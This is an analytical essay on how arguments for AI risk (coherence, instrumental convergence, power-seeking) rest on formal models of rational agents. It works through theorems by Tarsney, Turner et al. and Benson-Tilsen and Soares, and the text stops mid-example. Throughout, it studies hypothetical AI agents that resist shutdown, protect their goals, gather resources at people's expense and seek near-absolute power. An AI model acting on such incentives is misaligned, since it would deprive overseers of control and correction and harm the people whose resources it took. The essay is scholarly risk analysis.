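# How AI Risk Arguments Depend on the Formal Model of a Rational Agent

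## The three arguments and the choices hidden in the word "agent"

In decision theory and economics, a rational agent is anything that has preferences among possible results and beliefs about what its actions will bring about, and chooses its actions based on both. Several of the best-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous are about agents in this sense. They start from what a capable agent would have to be like, whatever it wanted, rather than from the details of any machine, and end with behaviour that people would find hard to control.

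Much of the case for AI risk rests on three arguments. According to the coherence argument, an agent will sometimes give up things it values for nothing unless it chooses as if it maximised a single numerical score, so advanced agents will come to choose that way. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation or gathering resources. The power-seeking argument extends this to the claim that, by default, most agents will try to gain and keep power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of results, and will resist attempts to shut them down.

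Each claim has a proof or a detailed defence for some formal model of an agent, but not always for the same model. An agent that cares only about the final outcome can behave quite differently from one that also cares how it got there, so a theorem about the first kind may not hold for the second. How much the arguments show about AI therefore depends on the choice of model, which the word "agent" tends to hide.

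### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The standard model goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It starts from a set of outcomes. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each: "a 50% chance of A, otherwise B" is a lottery, and so is "A for certain". The agent compares lotteries, ranking one at least as high as another. If the ranking holds in one direction only, the agent strictly prefers the higher lottery; if it holds in both, the agent is indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

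- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which the agent prefers. If it prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1 it prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".
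- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. No outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps every probability.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

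EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … + pₙ·u(oₙ)

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Completeness and continuity, together with the other two axioms, guarantee some probability at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If the chance of A in that gamble is 70%, then u(B) = 0.7. Now take a coin toss between B and C. Independence lets the agent replace B with the equally good gamble, which turns the coin toss into a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C, with an expected utility of 0.35. Any lottery over the three outcomes reduces in this way to a gamble between A and C, and the agent prefers the lottery that gives the larger chance of A. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

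An agent that satisfies the theorem's axioms chooses as if it had a utility function, but it need not have one stored anywhere inside it. The modeller decides what counts as an outcome. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that any real system satisfies the axioms.

### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) tried to supply that reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his ten-minute conference presentation of the paper, gives the shortest version. He argued that any agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example was someone who drives around in circles, never ending up anywhere better, because they prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis.

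Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later wrote a fuller version, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, with pizza in place of cities. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They start with a slice of mushroom and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onion, and another back to mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion).

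Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. The pizza eater has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Refusing every trade would have left the eater with the same pizza and one more penny. Any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would have prevented the loss, so avoiding it doesn't require preferring a particular topping.

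This seems hard to fault as a demonstration that cyclic preferences lead to losses, but it falls well short of showing that an agent must maximise expected utility. Omohundro presented the link between exploitation and expected utility as part of the established theorem, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's result rests only on axioms and doesn't involve trades or losses. Justifying the axioms by the need to avoid losses requires a separate money pump for each one, and completeness in particular has proved difficult to defend this way. Yudkowsky describes the demonstrations on Arbital as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to harder mathematics for the proofs.

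Even if incoherence harms an agent, it takes a further argument to show that advanced AI will be coherent. Omohundro argued that an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself will look for every possible vulnerability and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. Markets and natural selection, by contrast, select against only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting. Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that if a machine is much cleverer than people, it will look coherent to them because they won't be able to spot its remaining mistakes.

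Neither reason shows how strong the pressure is. Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea of instrumental convergence, doubted in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the related arguments about betting give agents any strong general reason to make their probabilities consistent. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that declines to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves effort. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace listed four conditions that must hold before the threat of loss changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The agent must respond by wanting to become coherent, rather than by concluding that the loss was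 fine because each trade was good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. Grace concluded that some pressure towards coherence exists, but that it may be so weak that it often makes no difference. That seems right on the evidence so far. Even a fully coherent agent might do nothing alarming, since any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories.

### From coherence to convergent means and power

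Omohundro argued directly from the utility function to what he called drives, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He used the example of a chess-playing robot because it sounds harmless. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so almost any action that prevents this scores higher on its utility function than allowing it. If someone changes its goal, its future self will work towards something else, so it protects its utility function. More space, time, matter and free energy would help with nearly any goal, including chess, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to goal protection, such as an agent that deliberately adds a taste for revenge to its utility function so that others will believe its threats.

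Bostrom put the idea more carefully and gave it its present name. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If that is right, we cannot infer a system's final goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict some of its intermediate aims. Bostrom proposed five: self-preservation, keeping its final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He argued that achieving any of these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that a superintelligence built only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, and that humans might be both a resource and a threat.

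He added qualifications that later retellings tend to drop. Expansion may not be worth the resources it takes for agents without efficient technology, or for agents that face rivals of similar strength.

Neither man discusses power much explicitly in his paper. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) observes that most of the means they propose can still be understood in terms of power: an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue its goals, and resources, information and better cognition all add to an existing agent's power. The best-known argument built on power is by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and has six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for them; (2) there will be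 strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

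Carlsmith wrote that he was trying not to rely on models of utility maximisation. His central hypothesis is only that suitably strategic planners will by default have incentives to gain power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. This makes his argument less vulnerable to the problems with the coherence argument, but it still needs a model of the agent. Incentives vary in strength, and whether an agent would act on one depends on how it weighs power against whatever else it cares about. Tarsney instead assumes an expected utility maximiser. He calls this a substantive assumption, and says he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will produce such agents because other agents suffer sure losses. One can therefore reject the coherence argument and still defend instrumental convergence, but the conclusion covers only the agents one has assumed.

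### Useful, rational to pursue, pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's thesis states that certain things would help with most goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that the second claim does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Whether a means is rational to pursue depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks, and the alternatives. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be acting irrationally if it stopped to hoard resources on the way to the shop.

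A common reply is that the costs would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is just something the agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low is claiming to know its desires, which is inconsistent with orthogonality. Gallow is perhaps only partly right. A more capable agent needs less time and fuel to acquire the same thing, whatever it wants. But how much it minds using that time and fuel does depend on its goals, as Gallow argues.

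A still stronger claim is that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes this from the claim that they would pursue power at all. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would do serious harm to get a lot of it, and fewer still want permanent control over everyone. The premises about disempowerment therefore require an argument that AI agents would want power so much that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it.

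A defender of Bostrom could correctly reply that the pi-calculating agent has no such scruples, because nothing in its goal refers to people. The disagreement is then about how likely such goals are, and it is not enough to argue that AI systems may be misaligned. As Thorstad points out, a system that cares slightly too much whether people drink green tea has an undesirable goal, but no one need fear it. The power-seeking argument requires agents that give human losses far too little weight. Formal models of rational choice mainly help determine whether seeking power is rational for a given agent. They are less useful for determining how much harm the agent would accept along the way, unless they include that harm among the things it can care about.

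### What a model of an agent has to settle

Defining an agent formally requires at least six decisions, and most of the arguments above leave several of them unspecified.

- What does utility attach to? It could be the final outcome, meaning the state in which the decision problem ends, whatever path led there. It could be a running total of rewards, or the trajectory, which is the whole path of states, observations or actions. Tarsney uses final outcomes. Gallow lets the agent also care about which act it performed, on the grounds that a real agent devoted to pi might mind interrupting its calculations to go and seize resources.
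- Which of the four axioms does the agent satisfy?
- How does it work out the probabilities that go with an act? Gallow writes the expected utility of an act A as the sum, over every way W the world might be, of D(W)·P_A(W), where D(W) is how well W satisfies the agent's desires and P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that the agent does A. Under causal decision theory that is the probability that W would result if the agent did A. Under evidential decision theory it is the probability of W given the news that the agent has done A. These can differ when, say, somebody has already predicted the choice.
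- Does it keep to its plans? With sophisticated choice, an agent first predicts what its later self will choose and plans around that. With resolute choice, it picks the best whole plan and then sticks to it, even where a fresh calculation would favour something else.
- Where does the goal come from? To model ignorance of an agent's goals, several authors use a random utility function, drawn from a distribution that favours no result in advance. Gallow grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is likelier to want to do that task than to want something picked at random.
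- How close to optimal is it? Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility and resources cost it nothing, it will go on gathering them in order to check its count again and again, for ever smaller gains in certainty. An agent content with "almost certainly 32" would stop.

### A small decision problem

An example makes these decisions easier to compare. At step 1, an agent picks "stop" or "continue", and at step 2 it issues one of three commands. The commands lead to three different final states, a, b and c, if the agent continued, but if it stopped, they have no effect and the final state is "off".

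| Step 1 | Command 1 | Command 2 | Command 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | a | b | c |
| Stop | off | off | off |

"Stop" means letting the operators shut the system down, and a, b and c are the things it could do if it kept running. Continuing carries no penalty, nothing happens by chance, and the agent knows the whole table from the start. The problem has six paths but only four final states, because three of the paths end in "off".

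The question is how likely an agent with unknown goals is to continue. An agent that tossed a coin at step 1 would continue half the time. Gallow counts an act as a convergent means, in a weak sense, if an agent with randomly chosen desires chooses it from n available acts with probability greater than 1/n, which is one half for the two acts at step 1. A probability above one half would show that randomly chosen goals tend to make continuing rational, but not that the agent would hurt anyone to continue, since the example includes no one it could hurt.

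## Agents that care only about the final outcome

The arguments for AI risk are strongest when the agent cares only about the final outcome. The running example has four possible outcomes: a, b, c and "off". If their utilities are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. With probability 3/4 the favourite is a, b or c, and the agent continues and issues the matching command. It stops only if the favourite is "off", which has probability 1/4.

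Continuing is usually the better choice because it leads to three final states and stopping leads to one, not because the agent values staying switched on for its own sake. With m final states after continuing and one after stopping, the probability that continuing is better is m/(m + 1), or about 99% when m is 100. This probability depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. A modeller who treated a and b as the same outcome would list three final states instead of four, and the probability would fall from 3/4 to 2/3.

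### Tarsney's model

Tarsney looked for results that cover any finite decision problem of this kind and assume less about the distribution of goals. His agent moves through a decision tree. At each branching point, either the agent chooses or chance decides with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, which may include randomising. Each strategy produces a lottery over final outcomes, so each position in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent can still bring about. An expected utility maximiser values a position by the best lottery in that set, regardless of the route it took or the options it turned down earlier.

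The agent's utility function comes from a distribution that must meet three conditions. It must be symmetric, so that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change an assignment's probability. It must be regular, which means that every range of utility assignments has a nonzero probability. And it must give zero probability to functions that rate all outcomes equally, because a system with such a function effectively has no goals. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. An agent that faces a tie chooses at random.

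Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for relations that rank some positions above others. The grades depend on how a random agent chooses between any two positions that the relation ranks. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

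### Four ways to have more power

Power, for Tarsney, is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He gives four versions of "wider".

Position X gives more power than position Y by inclusion if every lottery available at Y is also available at X, and X offers at least one more. This relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent at X can do anything it could have done at Y, so X is never worse. To see that X is better for some agents, treat each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the outcomes. The lotteries available at Y form a convex region, because the agent can randomise between any two of them. A flat surface can always separate such a region from a point outside it, and the slope of that surface defines a utility function that ranks the outside lottery above everything at Y. Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking,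 so regularity guarantees them some probability. Agents with these functions choose X, and indifferent agents toss a coin, so the probability of choosing X is above one half. It can be less than 1, because an agent's favourite lottery may be available at both positions.

Interiority is a stricter condition. It requires X to offer every lottery available at Y, as well as any lottery that differs from one of these by a small enough amount. This relation is absolutely convergent. If an agent takes its best lottery at Y and moves a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, the result is better than anything at Y and is available at X. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another therefore chooses X.

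In practice, one option rarely includes all the lotteries of another, so Tarsney relaxes the requirement by allowing outcomes to be relabelled. X has more power by permuted inclusion if some relabelling of the outcomes turns Y's lotteries into part of X's. This kind of power is only weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer Y's lotteries to their relabelled copy as the other way round, and adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it worse. But the added lotteries may not make a random agent more likely to choose X. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down has more power. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent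 with the opposite preference goes down. These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery doesn't change the split because it helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

Permuted interiority requires X to contain the relabelled copy with room to spare, and this restores strict convergence. Some agents only just prefer Y to its copy. Since X offers slightly better lotteries than the copy does, these agents prefer X to Y, which breaks what would otherwise be an even split. Convergence is still not absolute. Suppose stopping gives an 80% chance of "off", with the rest spread evenly over a, b and c, while continuing gives only lotteries very close to an 80% chance of a, with the rest spread evenly. An agent that loves "off" will stop. (Tarsney's own counterexample uses mixtures of two outcomes out of four, which form a line with no interior on his definition, but this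 one makes the same point.)

The running example satisfies only permuted inclusion, because "off" is not available to an agent that continues. Tarsney's theorem therefore guarantees only a probability of at least one half, so 3/4 has to come from direct calculation. Two small changes to the example produce the stronger relations.

| "Continue" lets the agent pick from | "Stop" leads to | Relation | Guarantee | Probability of continuing, with independent utilities |
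|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | off | permuted inclusion | at least 1/2 | 3/4 |
| a, b, c, off | off | inclusion | more than 1/2 | 7/8 |
| a, b, c, off | each of the four with probability 1/4 | interiority | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, an agent whose favourite outcome is "off" can get it with either option at step 1, so it tosses a coin to choose. This adds half of 1/4 to the original 3/4, for a total of 7/8.

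Gallow warns that some definitions make it trivial that power is worth having, such as defining "power" as the ability to pursue your own ends at no cost. Tarsney's relations avoid this because they don't refer to what the agent wants. His first two proofs are elementary, as he admits, but they matter for risk. If X beats Y by interiority, every agent with any preferences will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach X instead of Y. If X beats Y by inclusion, some agents will accept such a risk, and no agent will take a risk to reach Y instead.

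### Survival, information and resources

These relations cover three of the means that Omohundro and Bostrom proposed, including survival. An agent that no longer exists has one strategy, doing nothing, and so one lottery. If it had survived, it could usually have produced the same lottery by choosing to do nothing. Survival therefore ranks above destruction under inclusion, and typically under interiority as well. "Survival" may need to be read loosely. Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine or running copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

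Similarly, free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options and often adds some. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and the agent wins by guessing which side is up. Without looking, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it looks first, it can win for certain, lose for certain, or ignore what it saw and keep the 50% chance. Tarsney relates this to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. Bostrom lists assumptions behind such results that often fail in practice, such as that the agent values knowledge only as a means and that other agents cannot read its mind.

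The case for resources requires more idealisation. If extra money, energy or computing power raised the agent's chance of success at whatever it tried, having more would beat having less by interiority. But acquiring resources usually uses up something, if only time, so some lotteries that were available before no longer are. Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly, but defends the results as useful approximations, like economists' results about infinitely repeated games.

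### Why no complete ranking of power predicts choice

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no numerical measure of power can rank every pair and still predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two positions, which we can call the veto and the boost. With four outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The boost lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

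| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the veto to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent takes the boost to maximize its chance of the one good outcome. A distribution that contains only one kind of agent breaks the regularity condition, but distributions that satisfy all three conditions can come arbitrarily close to this. A random agent is therefore almost certain to choose the veto under some admissible distributions and the boost under others. Any ranking of the two options, including a tie, will give a wrong prediction for some of these distributions.

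One measure that Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. This average is 31/48 for both the veto and the boost, so we learn nothing from it about either kind of agent. Writing out the expected utilities shows that an agent takes the veto when its two middle utilities add up to more than its best and worst together. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/2.

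Even for this model, which is the most favourable to the risk arguments, "agents tend to seek power" is an incomplete prediction. To predict what an agent will do, we also need either a situation in which one option gives more power to achieve nearly any goal, or some knowledge of how the agent's goals arise. Tarsney concludes that any concept of power derived from first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict behaviour.

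### Near-absolute power

The difficulty largely disappears when one of the options is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals, and absolute power ranks above every other position by inclusion. In the four-outcome example, it guarantees both kinds of agent a utility of 1, which is double what the hard-to-please agent gets from the boost. The easy-to-please agent already gets 1 from the veto, so it would give up nothing to gain absolute power.

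An agent is unlikely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides.

How much we can learn about AI from the theorems then depends on the conditions we expect AI systems to face. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions concern an agent with no significant rivals. Such an agent could launch one self-replicating space probe and then gather resources across much of the observable universe. If competitors had already claimed those resources, a late starter might have nowhere to expand. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith suggests that classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption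 that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, a system deciding whether to seek power faces harder trade-offs. If it is one of many systems and can be caught, we can predict rather little about its behavior from the fact that power is generally useful.

### Costs, rivals and aversion to power

Tarsney leaves it to others to estimate how large these effects are. He thinks the exact odds matter less than one might suppose, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when the attempt might fail and failure would leave it much worse off.

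The running example gives a rough idea of how much risk these agents would accept. Suppose continuing has a probability p of ending in a disaster with utility 0, and the other utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If M is the highest of the agent's utilities for a, b and c, the agent continues when "off" is worth less than (1 − p)·M. For a given M, this has probability (1 − p)·M. Since M averages 3/4, the overall chance of continuing is 3/4 × (1 − p). When p is 1/3, that chance is one half, so half of all random agents in this example would accept a one-in-three risk of the worst outcome on their scale to avoid shutdown. If the distribution had more easy-to-please agents, the share would be lower.

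An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group would accept any topping one of them proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become rivals when they want different things and won't give way, and his theorems don't establish when that happens.

An agent might also dislike seeking power as such. Absolute convergence would then fail, since a strong enough aversion can outweigh any gain. Tarsney suspects that the weaker grades would survive, because someone ignorant of the agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. The running example supports this. If the agent is equally likely to like or dislike the act of continuing, independently of its other utilities, the probability falls from 3/4 towards 1/2 as that feeling gets stronger, but never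 below 1/2. Gallow examines agents that care about acts and paths more generally, and finds weaker tendencies than Bostrom claimed.

All of this assumes that goals are random, and Tarsney gives no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like that. Thorstad makes the same objection to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which also rely on relabelling outcomes but concern agents that add up rewards over time. In his example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the preferences of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates more relabellings that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

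This objection seems right about the figure of 3/4 and about both permuted relations, since they depend on symmetry. If training reliably produced agents that ranked "off" first, the probability of continuing would be zero however many other states there were. But the objection does not apply to the interiority result, whose proof works for each utility function separately and requires only that the agent prefer some outcome to another. An agent with Thorstad's values would also prefer a larger set of lotteries that contained its current set in its interior, and could use the added lotteries to help more old ladies. Thorstad rightly disputes that such an agent would do harm to get them.

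### An earlier theorem about resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, studied a setting in which one party's gain can be another's loss. Their universe consists of separate regions, one of which might contain humanity. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions. (Tarsney groups this paper with work on agents that add up rewards over time, and Thorstad describes the model in that way too, but in the original only the final state counts.)

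The theorem depends on a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a plan for one region that always gives back at least the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Let u be the most value the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan worth v in the other regions, without using anything that plan needs. If the agent is indifferent to region i and v is greater than u, every optimal strategy takes resources from region i.

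The result extends to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states. If v > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region, because a strategy that takes nothing gets at most u plus the region's best value, while the best strategy that takes resources gets at least v plus the region's worst value. If u = 10 and v = 14, an agent with Δ = 3 will take the resources, but an agent with Δ = 5 may or may not, since the condition no longer holds.

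A toy "Bit Universe" illustrates this. Each region is a row of cells that contain 0, 1 or X. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it permanently into X and releases a unit of energy, while flipping a 0 to a 1 uses a unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the human region no weight, and the other regions initially contain enough 0s, it burns all of the human region's cells or all but one. If it gives the region positive weight, it burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who had other plans for those cells lose out.

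Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects a powerful AI to leave humans alone must show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than the AI gained. They think this is implausible because each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. In their model, the agent trades with people only when trade yields more resources than force would.

The theorem assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that the utilities of the regions add up. It also assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, however hard it is to compute. In the model, the agent is outside the world it acts on, which, as they acknowledge, makes survival awkward to represent. Other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region. The theorem is about what follows from a particular utility function and, unlike Tarsney's results, does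 not cover how common the dangerous goals are.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the indifferent case unsurprising and compares it to how he treats coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. In the other case, he observes, designers choose the weight on the human region, and if they made it large, the agent would bring in resources from elsewhere. This is a fair reply to the theorem, which gives no reason to expect a low weight. It is a weaker reply to the Bit Universe, where an agent that puts a large weight on the human region fills it with 1s whether or not its inhabitants want them. To protect them, the designers would also have to get the agent to value the states that people prefer.

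## Agents that add up rewards over time

The agents in the previous section care only about where a decision problem ends. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually assumes a different kind of agent, which receives a reward at every step and tries to maximize the total. The best-known theorems about power-seeking concern agents of this kind, and how far those theorems apply depends heavily on how much the agent cares about later rewards.

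### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, however the agent got there. A reward function R gives each state a number. Finally, a discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts against one now. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on values that path at

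R(s₀) + γ·R(s₁) + γ²·R(s₂) + …

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% when γ = 0.5.

The running example needs one extra state to fit this model. "Continue" now leads to a state called "ready", where the agent issues its command. Once the agent is in a, b, c or off, it stays there and collects the same reward at every step.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let M be the largest of R(a), R(b) and R(c). The reward of the starting state cancels out because the agent gets it either way. Continuing is then better when

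(1 − γ)·R(ready) + γ·M > R(off)

The left side always lies between 0 and 1, so the chance that a uniform R(off) falls below it is equal to the left side itself. R(ready) averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, which gives

probability of continuing = (1 − γ)·1/2 + γ·3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

| Discount factor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.75% | 75% |

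An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the reward of the next state, and "ready" is as likely to have a higher reward than "off" as the reverse. As the discount factor approaches 1, the single reward for passing through "ready" stops affecting the agent's choice, and the agent behaves like one that cares only about the final outcome.

### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for results that hold without assuming uniform rewards. They describe an agent's options by visit distributions, which list how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. If γ = 0.9 in the running example, an agent that stops makes 1 visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to "off". An agent that continues and issues command 1 makes 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to "ready" and 8.1 to a. A policy's value is the sum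 of each state's discounted visits times its reward, so the set of visit distributions available from a state is a complete list of what the agent can do there.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The natural measure is the value V*(s, γ) that an optimal policy achieves from state s, averaged over possible reward functions, but this needs two corrections. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't influence, so they subtract it. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns it into an average reward per future step:

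POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. With uniform rewards, "off" has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can get only one random reward. "Ready" has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. Neither figure depends on the discount factor, so continuing always leads to more POWER. Yet an agent with γ = 0 continues only half the time.

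An action can therefore lead to more POWER without being the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example where this happens even at γ = 1. The agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3, but moving to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

### What "most" means, and the two theorems

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being off, then "off" has the most POWER of any state. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues count permutations of a reward function. For example, a reward function might give 3 to "off" and 2, 1 and 0 to a, b and c. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. In 6 of them "off" gets the 3, so a very patient agent stops, and in the other 18 it continues.

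Here, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting distribution, at least as many permutations support the claim as support its opposite. The starting point can also be a single known reward function.

They prove two theorems that hold at every discount factor:

- **More options give more power.** If the visit distributions available from state s include a relabelled copy of those available from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward functions.
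- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose that actions a and a′ lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way, and that the visit distributions available after a include a relabelled copy of those available after a′. Then for most reward functions a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′.

The relabelling must swap pairs of states. Such a swap turns each distribution that favours the smaller set of options into a different one that favours the larger set, so the distributions favouring the smaller set can never outnumber those favouring the larger set. Tarsney's result on permuted inclusion relies on the same symmetry.

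Some consequences of the theorem about options are harmless. For example, breaking a vase in a room reduces what the agent can do later, so the theorem suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. It can't leave a room it has entered. Each room has an entrance and two corners, and the agent can move back and forth between the corners. In the right room, it can also stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in only one corner, and if it visits the other, it must go back at the next step.

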